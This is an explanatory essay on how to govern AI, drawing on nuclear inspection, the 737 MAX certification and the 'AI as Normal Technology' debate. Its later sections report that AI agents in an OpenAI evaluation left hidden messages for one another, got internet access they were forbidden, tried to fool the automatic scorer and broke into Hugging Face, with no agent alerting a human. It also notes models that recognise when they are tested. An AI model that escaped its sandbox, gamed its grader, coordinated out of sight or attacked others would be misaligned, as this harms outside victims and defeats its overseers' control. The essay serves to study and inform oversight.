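Inspection also depends on politics. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Sceptics say governments agree even less about the risks of AI than they did about the bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an agency modelled on the IAEA and replies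 that such a body can start small. The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states now belong to the agency. But that growth took decades, and the members still had to accept some inspection at the start.

Security agreements for other technologies also had to give outside inspectors access to secret sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of such agreements, concludes that verification is essential but that states must balance openness against privacy. For AI, inspectors might want to see a company's code or enter its data centres, which hold its most valuable secrets.

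Even good inspectors cannot make a government comply. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the treaty requires only 90 days' notice. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. Rost gives the agency his top mark for accountability but rates its power to correct violations as strained, because enforcement depends on the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the two cases clearly show that catching a violation is not enough to stop it.

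### When the approver relies on the maker

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software acting on a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had long allowed Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. A US House committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate.

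Delegation of this kind makes sense because an agency can't employ a specialist in every component of every aircraft, and the manufacturer already does. But it works only if the agency knows enough to check its delegates and the delegates can report bad news without damaging their careers.

An AI regulator would face even more pressure to delegate. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even if a new agency copied the FAA's rules, it could still depend on developers' staff to judge whether a model had passed.

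Having more than one aviation regulator mattered in the case of the 737 MAX. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and Europe's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. If a single international body had been in charge and had reasoned as the FAA did, passengers in China and Europe would have kept flying on the plane for longer.

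### One central body or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of international organisations to address the question in their title, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution oversees a set of AI issues, and they weigh six considerations.

| Consideration | Which way it points | Example |
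|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements stretch the budgets and staff of those who take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months; the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 |
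| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators watered down the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a landmine ban elsewhere; rich countries moved intellectual property to the WTO over poorer countries' protests |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

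Forum shopping means choosing the organisation most likely to give the desired result. Breadth versus depth is the choice between an agreement that many countries will sign and one that demands much of its signatories.

The examples illustrate the considerations but cannot show how often each one prevails, and some can be read another way. For instance, the tariff talks that took 91 months cut tariffs by 38 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in 1947, so the extra years brought some benefit.

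Having several bodies can also do damage. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty made it harder to meet the goals of the climate treaty. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. AI bodies could conflict in a similar way if one urged companies to publish their models for the sake of openness while another tried to prevent the release of dangerous ones.

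Even so, Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". One reason is rigidity, which Stix also warned about. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s.

Another argument against a single body is that it gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, although their summary of the case says only that the organisation was accused of yielding to such influence. They also admit that having many bodies can favour rich companies, which, unlike charities, can send people to every meeting of every body.

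The worst outcome may be an ineffective body that survives, because governments can point to it whenever somebody proposes a better one. If it collapses in public, people may lose faith in the idea of international AI governance. With several bodies, all of them would have to fail at once to do the same harm.

Good design can reduce these risks. For example, a founding treaty can expire unless its members renew it, or cover one subject at first and add others later. Cihon and colleagues wanted governments to watch whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to before deciding if centralisation was worth the risk. Their advice concerns international bodies, so a country could follow it and still have a single AI regulator at home.

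### What carries over

Incident reporting and independent investigation carry over to AI most easily, because governments can decide who must hand over information and who may examine it while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Beyond Training* reports a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's AI incident rules by separating incident reports from liability and setting up independent investigators.

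The burden of proof also carries over to AI as a legal rule. Hatz describes a version from nuclear safety in which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit. But officials also need agreed tests for what counts as proof. Without them, a strict agency would block nearly everything, and a lenient one would accept whatever the company submitted. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for pre-release approval of frontier models, but only after governments have worked seriously on several prerequisites.

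Nuclear-style inspection requires something inspectors can count. They may be able to count chips to monitor the training of very large models, but no one has found an equivalent for models that already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none was a perfect fit but that each offered lessons.

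There are so many precedents that people can choose one to suit a conclusion they have already reached. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for the AI regulation he wanted, while the researcher Gary Marcus preferred the FDA. Reason magazine cited the same two agencies as proof that regulation stifles new technology.

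The heads of AI companies still disagree about which existing regulator to copy and who should hold the power. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a regulator like the FAA, a government agency. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Under his plan, AI companies would fund the body that tests their models.

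Hatz argues that analogies are useful even when they fail. Working out why nuclear inspection wouldn't work for software, for instance, teaches us something about software. That is fair, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between Amodei's model and Hassabis's. The legislator would learn more by asking each of them which conditions his model depends on and what happened when those conditions were missing. Amodei would then have to say who, in an FAA for AI, would do the checking that Boeing's employees did on the 737 MAX.

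## The view that AI is a normal technology

Amodei and Hassabis disagree about which regulator to copy, but both want a body that examines AI models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that most of the protection has to come instead from the hospitals, banks and software firms that use the models, and from the agencies that already regulate those organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published their case in April 2025 as an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*.

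Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. By calling AI normal, they mean first that it is a tool people control today. They also predict that people can stay in control for the foreseeable future without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that the economic effects will spread over decades. Finally, they say people should treat AI as a powerful tool and not as a separate species. Several of their critics accept that people control AI today but doubt the prediction.

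Several critics have objected to the word "normal". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt rather abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the broad automation of human work that Narayanan foresees. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk on AI in education, criticizes the label from the opposite direction, objecting to the rhetoric of calling AI normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word means neither mundane nor predictable.

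### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a new language model, from the products that companies build with them and from adoption, when people change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity, for example, had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

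Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can hurt people. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that such surveys miss the use of models inside companies' own software, and probably the heaviest individual users. More broadly, the blogger argues that slow adoption reflects the pace of institutions and does not show what the technology will be able to do once they have caught up,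 or that a gradual change must resemble earlier ones.

### Control by familiar means

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps: capable systems gain power, then use it against people. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power.

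People who hold this view recommend methods mostly from engineering and computer security. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The bank can let the agent see only the accounts it needs, send large transfers to a human for approval, keep a log for auditors and make every payment reversible for a day. Banks have long placed similar limits on human clerks. A circuit breaker can also halt all payments if their number suddenly jumps, like the new automatic curbs that stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010.

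Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, with regulation covering cases where that incentive is too weak. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution, the best safety record and the most success, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example covers only a few companies, and the outcome of Tesla's aggressive approach was still unknown when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

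"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that market pressure did little to make social media safer. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, regulators were slow, and researchers still argue about how much harm the feeds did. Market pressure works better when people can trace an injury to a product. People can usually tell which company's car hit a pedestrian, but a hospital may never learn which model helped a criminal break into its network.

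The argument also assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. Chess casts doubt on this assumption. Teams of a human and a computer once seemed stronger than computers alone, but oliviahelens notes that by about 2013 the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards speed. oliviahelens replies that AI has also made striking progress in predicting the shapes of proteins and proving theorems, where speed was not what held people back.

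Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger oliviahelens thinks both are already proving wrong, and cites a projection that models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027 and a 2025 study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them. But matching forecasters is not outperforming them, and people who change their minds in a debate are not necessarily acting against their own interests. The blogger also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These are more relevant to the second prediction, but individual cases cannot show that AI persuades better than a person would.

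### Speculative risks and early tests

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system causes disaster by pursuing something its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, by which they mean that it may turn out to be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade does not describe a speculative risk, because nobody can measure today what leaders will do in eight years.

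oliviahelens argues that AI is more like nuclear war than the asteroid, since the outcome depends on billions of decisions by developers, users and attackers. Each comparison fits part of the problem. Researchers can investigate whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive systems, but they can't measure whether some company will deploy one anyway.

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. An organisation would demand good behaviour in small tasks before trusting a system with large ones, so it would never give large tasks to a system that took orders too literally.

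This claim holds only if bad behaviour appears while the stakes are low and the developer stops and fixes the system before it can do serious damage. Evidence against it would be a system that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, a company that saw the problem and carried on, or a test that itself caused the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents harmed an outsider during an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

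A dangerous system could pass safety tests, most obviously by deceiving the testers. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that testers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. Their safeguard also depends on how companies respond to a bad result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026), David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, criticised the company for fixing problems only when they emerge. That approach is reasonable for a robot that fetches paperclips, but not for a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to correct, as Shapira fears.

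### Why they reject probabilities

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes would have governments choose policy by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picking the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probabilities. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

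Whether a law is worth its cost can depend on the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose a licensing law would cost 10 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing 10 trillion. The law would save 100 billion on average if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, but only 1 billion, less than it costs, if the chance is 0.01 per cent. Two sincere forecasters could easily disagree by that much. In practice the law's effects would also be uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a restrictive law might even increase the risk.

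"AI as Normal Technology" raises a final objection on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It favors policies that people with very different values can accept, and that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

oliviahelens responds that even a small probability deserves priority when the possible loss is so large. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, and that calculations with infinities lead to absurd conclusions. But their own rule runs into Collingridge's dilemma, since a real danger could remain controversial until it was too late to prevent.

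### Resilience, and several regulators

In place of prevention based on forecasts, they propose resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. The work takes place before anything goes wrong, but it does not require anyone to predict exactly what will. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four classes:

1. Protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind.
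2. Building the capacity to respond, by funding research on risks, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, and hiring technical experts into government.
3. Taking specific precautions that help whatever AI becomes, including early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
4. Spreading AI and authority over it more widely, by promoting competition, openly releasing models, giving defenders access to powerful systems and having several regulators.

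They hope everyone can agree on the first three classes. The fourth helps if AI is a normal technology, but they concede it might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies govern the same matter, belongs to that fourth class. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should ideally compete, and they praise the mixture of federal, state and local oversight of self-driving cars in the United States. The 737 MAX case supports them, since China and Europe grounded the plane before the United States did. However, several regulators can leave a gap that each assumes another will fill.

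By May 2026 they had identified a practical problem with resilience, which is that it needs many decision-makers to work together. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight Institute, says the US government is poor at this after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to share information, and someone has to help schools and small hospitals repair their software, all of which is much harder to arrange than an order to a handful of AI companies.

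### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. A government might license developers, ban the open release of models or restrict exports of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can work for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. To keep these limits in place, a government would need increasingly harsh measures.

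"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restricting access to powerful models creates single points of failure. If most software relies on a few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everybody, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that has relied on keeping a model secret is badly prepared if somebody steals it. Restricting access also means that only the few companies that hold the best models can study them closely for dangers.

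"AI as Normal Technology" proposes putting defences where attacks do damage, rather than relying on the model to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but spam filters and browser warnings can still stop the fraud. Against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous materials, whether the attacker learned the methods from AI or from a library. oliviahelens thinks this underrates the danger, because AI could lower the skill needed to design a pathogen even if it never acts on its own.

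People can reject nonproliferation without believing that progress will be slow. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that rapid advances could put catastrophic abilities within many people's reach, but she thinks a strict regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She too favours resilience.

In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that openly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by only about that long. A few months can still be valuable for repairing a power grid's software, but only if someone does the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such a delay can help when they say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

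### The dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important point for the design of institutions is that protection against one possible future can make another more dangerous.

| | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate control | A few firms and officials gain power, and one flaw can affect everyone | Governments can watch the few who have the strongest systems |
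| Spread control | Rivals and defenders limit one another, and failures stay smaller | More people can build or release a system that nobody can stop |

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise between the two rows will work. They advise governments to pursue the measures in their fourth class cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

That advice suits some of those measures better than others. A legislature that regrets having three regulators can merge them, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. Open release of the most capable models is much harder to defend on that test than polycentric oversight. A government unsure which future it faces could have several regulators and still be careful about open releases.

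Governments may concentrate control without settling the argument. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht describes American officials considering limits on open models, restricting the best systems to trusted partners and giving intelligence agencies more say over AI policy. He expects the state to take control of such a powerful technology whatever critics want, so he looks for security measures that also distribute some of the power.

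### What each side would build

The normal-technology view mainly supports the second of the four options for governing AI, which is to give existing bodies new powers or staff. A medical regulator would oversee AI in hospitals, and a transport regulator would oversee AI in cars. Where existing law is already adequate, the first option would be enough. Fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence is instead a reason to create a new body that licenses developers, or to try something new, such as the international "off switch" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants.

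Both sides can accept transparency and auditing requirements, as well as safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued or banned for testing a model in good faith. When Kapoor and Narayanan listed these measures in May 2026, they had not yet seen concrete federal action on any of them. Existing agencies could do most of this work, although auditing might justify a new body of a familiar kind, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

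The same essay opposes "extraordinary" interventions, which it defines by three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and if it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. None of these criteria depends on whether the intervention creates a special institution. A new auditing board that a legislature set up to check companies' claims would score low on all three, while a president's emergency order to an existing department could score high on all three without creating any new body.

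According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the 2025 essay argues against aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### A normal economy with abnormal risks

The essay of May 2026 replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts half of the thesis. He agrees that the American economy still looks normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But he thinks the risks are abnormal, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not foresee. He thinks this may justify keeping some products off the market. He also raises the possibility that AI, unlike cars, could improve itself.

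Kapoor and Narayanan answered that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since attackers don't have to rebuild a factory before using a new technology. Safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They pointed to programs that automatically search software for flaws, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download, yet which became mainly tools of defence. Still, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

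### What changed after the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise part of their argument. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September 2026, they admitted that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to deploying them widely. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at cyberattacks.

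The admission about precautions matters most for governance. In 2025 they had expected control of AI to come mostly from the market. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. This is the principal-agent problem again, and giving new powers to the regulators of hospitals or banks would not solve it, because the failure happened inside the developer.

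They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies organise their safety work. They would still put additional money into control, which limits what an agent can do whatever its aims, rather than into alignment. Their definition of extraordinary intervention also applies differently to harm done by a company's own agents. Restricting a developer because criminals might misuse its model burdens someone other than the culprit, but a developer whose own agents attack another company is directly responsible.

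Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding it, so society had a warning and reacted strongly. This is some evidence that early failures can be visible, but weaker evidence that they always will be, because any agent that hid its misbehaviour well would be missing from the known incidents. The incidents therefore support a weaker form of the early-test claim, in which failures give warning but companies may need outside pressure to act on it.

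In November the two joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, describe these trials as early evidence from two case studies.

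The announcement also emphasizes reform more than the 2025 essay did. Kapoor and colleagues call for "dramatic institutional change" and see a role for new institutions as well as existing ones. Some of that change is meant to secure AI's benefits rather than contain its dangers. For example, they ask whether regulators can make clinical trials faster if AI speeds up drug discovery.

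## Features said to set AI apart

Even the normal-technology view allows for some new institutions, though it doesn't specify which tasks might need them. People who want special institutions for AI usually point to a property they think no earlier regulator has faced. They mention five: AI changes fast, nobody can test it reliably, it acts without instruction, its worst harms may be permanent, and it can take part in its own governance. Each has a parallel outside AI, though some parallels are much closer than others.

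### Speed of change

One argument is that AI systems gain abilities faster than anyone can write rules for them. The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR published new estimates in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart had put the doubling time at about four months, which means eightfold growth in one year and 64-fold in two. Doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold growth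 in one year and a hundredfold in two.

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law requiring an audit of any model with a horizon of 40 hours. If the faster trend held, the leading models would by then complete tasks that take a person about 4,000 hours, or two years of work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that the trend describes real work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and agents manage much shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them. These figures don't refute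 METR's, because they measure how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length, while METR measures how long a task agents can complete at a given success rate. But they suggest that a company can't yet leave its agents to do a week's work unsupervised.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that both estimates are very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times.

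The closest parallels to AI are earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers. Dafoe thinks lessons from them apply to AI, but expects AI to transform economies faster than most of them did. Using a technology to improve itself is not wholly new either, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Frequent updates also have a precedent, since drug agencies approve each year's flu vaccine, usually with updated strains, without requiring the full series of trials again.

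The speed of AI progress mainly supports the second of the four options, giving existing bodies new powers or staff. A legislature can set the aim in a statute and let a technical agency revise the thresholds as models improve. The agency doesn't have to deal only with AI, but it needs staff who know how far to trust estimates like METR's.

### Tests that models outgrow

A reliable test would let a regulator predict from a model's results how it will behave once people use it. METR's experience shows how hard this is. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. But the uncertainty is much greater near the limit of the task set. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in the assumed length of tasks might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent,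 and it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. An estimate of 16 hours might therefore fall to about 11 hours, or to little more than six if the reduction were 60 per cent.

By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, but the problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

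Some of the new tasks require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tests of this kind cost far more than those a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, because somebody has to read an argument to judge it.

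Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, as Rost reported. The nearest parallel is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars for years carried software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later added road tests to the laboratory ones. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive code on purpose, whereas a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Investigators would then have no such code to find.

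Part of the trouble with AI testing is that outsiders can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement.

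Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that AI evaluators' access depends on company policy, and contrasts this with the independence required of bank examiners. A bank cannot turn away its examiner or withhold its records. A legislature could give AI evaluators the same access and independence by law without waiting for better tests.

That reform would need an inspectorate, either inside an existing agency or as a new body of a familiar kind. The third option looks stronger here than it did for speed, because few existing inspectorates have staff who can run these tests. Choosing an institution will not by itself produce a method for measuring judgement, but a body with secure funding and a legal right of access would be well placed to look for one.

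### Acting without instruction

An ordinary machine fails by doing its job badly, but an AI agent can also pursue a goal its operators gave it by taking steps that nobody asked for or that the operators tried to prevent.

The nearest parallel is the principal-agent problem. Dafoe compares controlling AI to the political problem of controlling corporations, armies and parties. He regards that problem as unsolved because the existing solutions are a patchwork and sometimes fail catastrophically, as in a military coup. A more ordinary failure occurred at the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet their managers' sales targets broke the rules by opening millions of accounts that customers had not requested.

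In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did something similar when the company tested how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident.

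Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main purpose seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, which did not make the check they were trying to evade, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

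### Who found out, and who investigated

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system, which it could not identify. By then, Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

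Other AI executives pressed for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report when the investigation ended, and published one on 26 August. It had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee.

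Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, carried out a separate inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could redact what they wrote, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. The inquiry did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The only source for what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, is therefore the company itself.

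By OpenAI's account, an agent left the first message during training on 12 May, and an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how much the messages mattered. Their repairs deleted the messages by chance, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI already had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests.

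OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them itself and will also judge whether its staff follow them.

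### Familiar failures and new ones

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer attacks, concludes that the main lessons predate the incident. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. The management failures were also mostly old.

| What happened | Closest precedent | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in May did not lead anyone to stop the tests | Safety reports that stall in a large organisation | Very close |
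| OpenAI ran a hazardous test with safeguards off | Operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems for a test in 1986 | Close |
| Hugging Face suffered from a test it had no part in | A factory accident that harms the neighbours | Very close |
| OpenAI limited what outsiders could investigate | Companies that set the scope of their own audits | Very close |
| Software attacked a target that no person had chosen | The Morris worm, an experiment that crippled thousands of computers in 1988 | Partial: the worm followed its author's code |
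| Hundreds of separate agents organised an attack within days | Employees who collude to cheat | Partial: employees can fear dismissal or prison |
| No agent alerted a human | Conspiracies in which nobody talks | Weak: large ones tend to leak |

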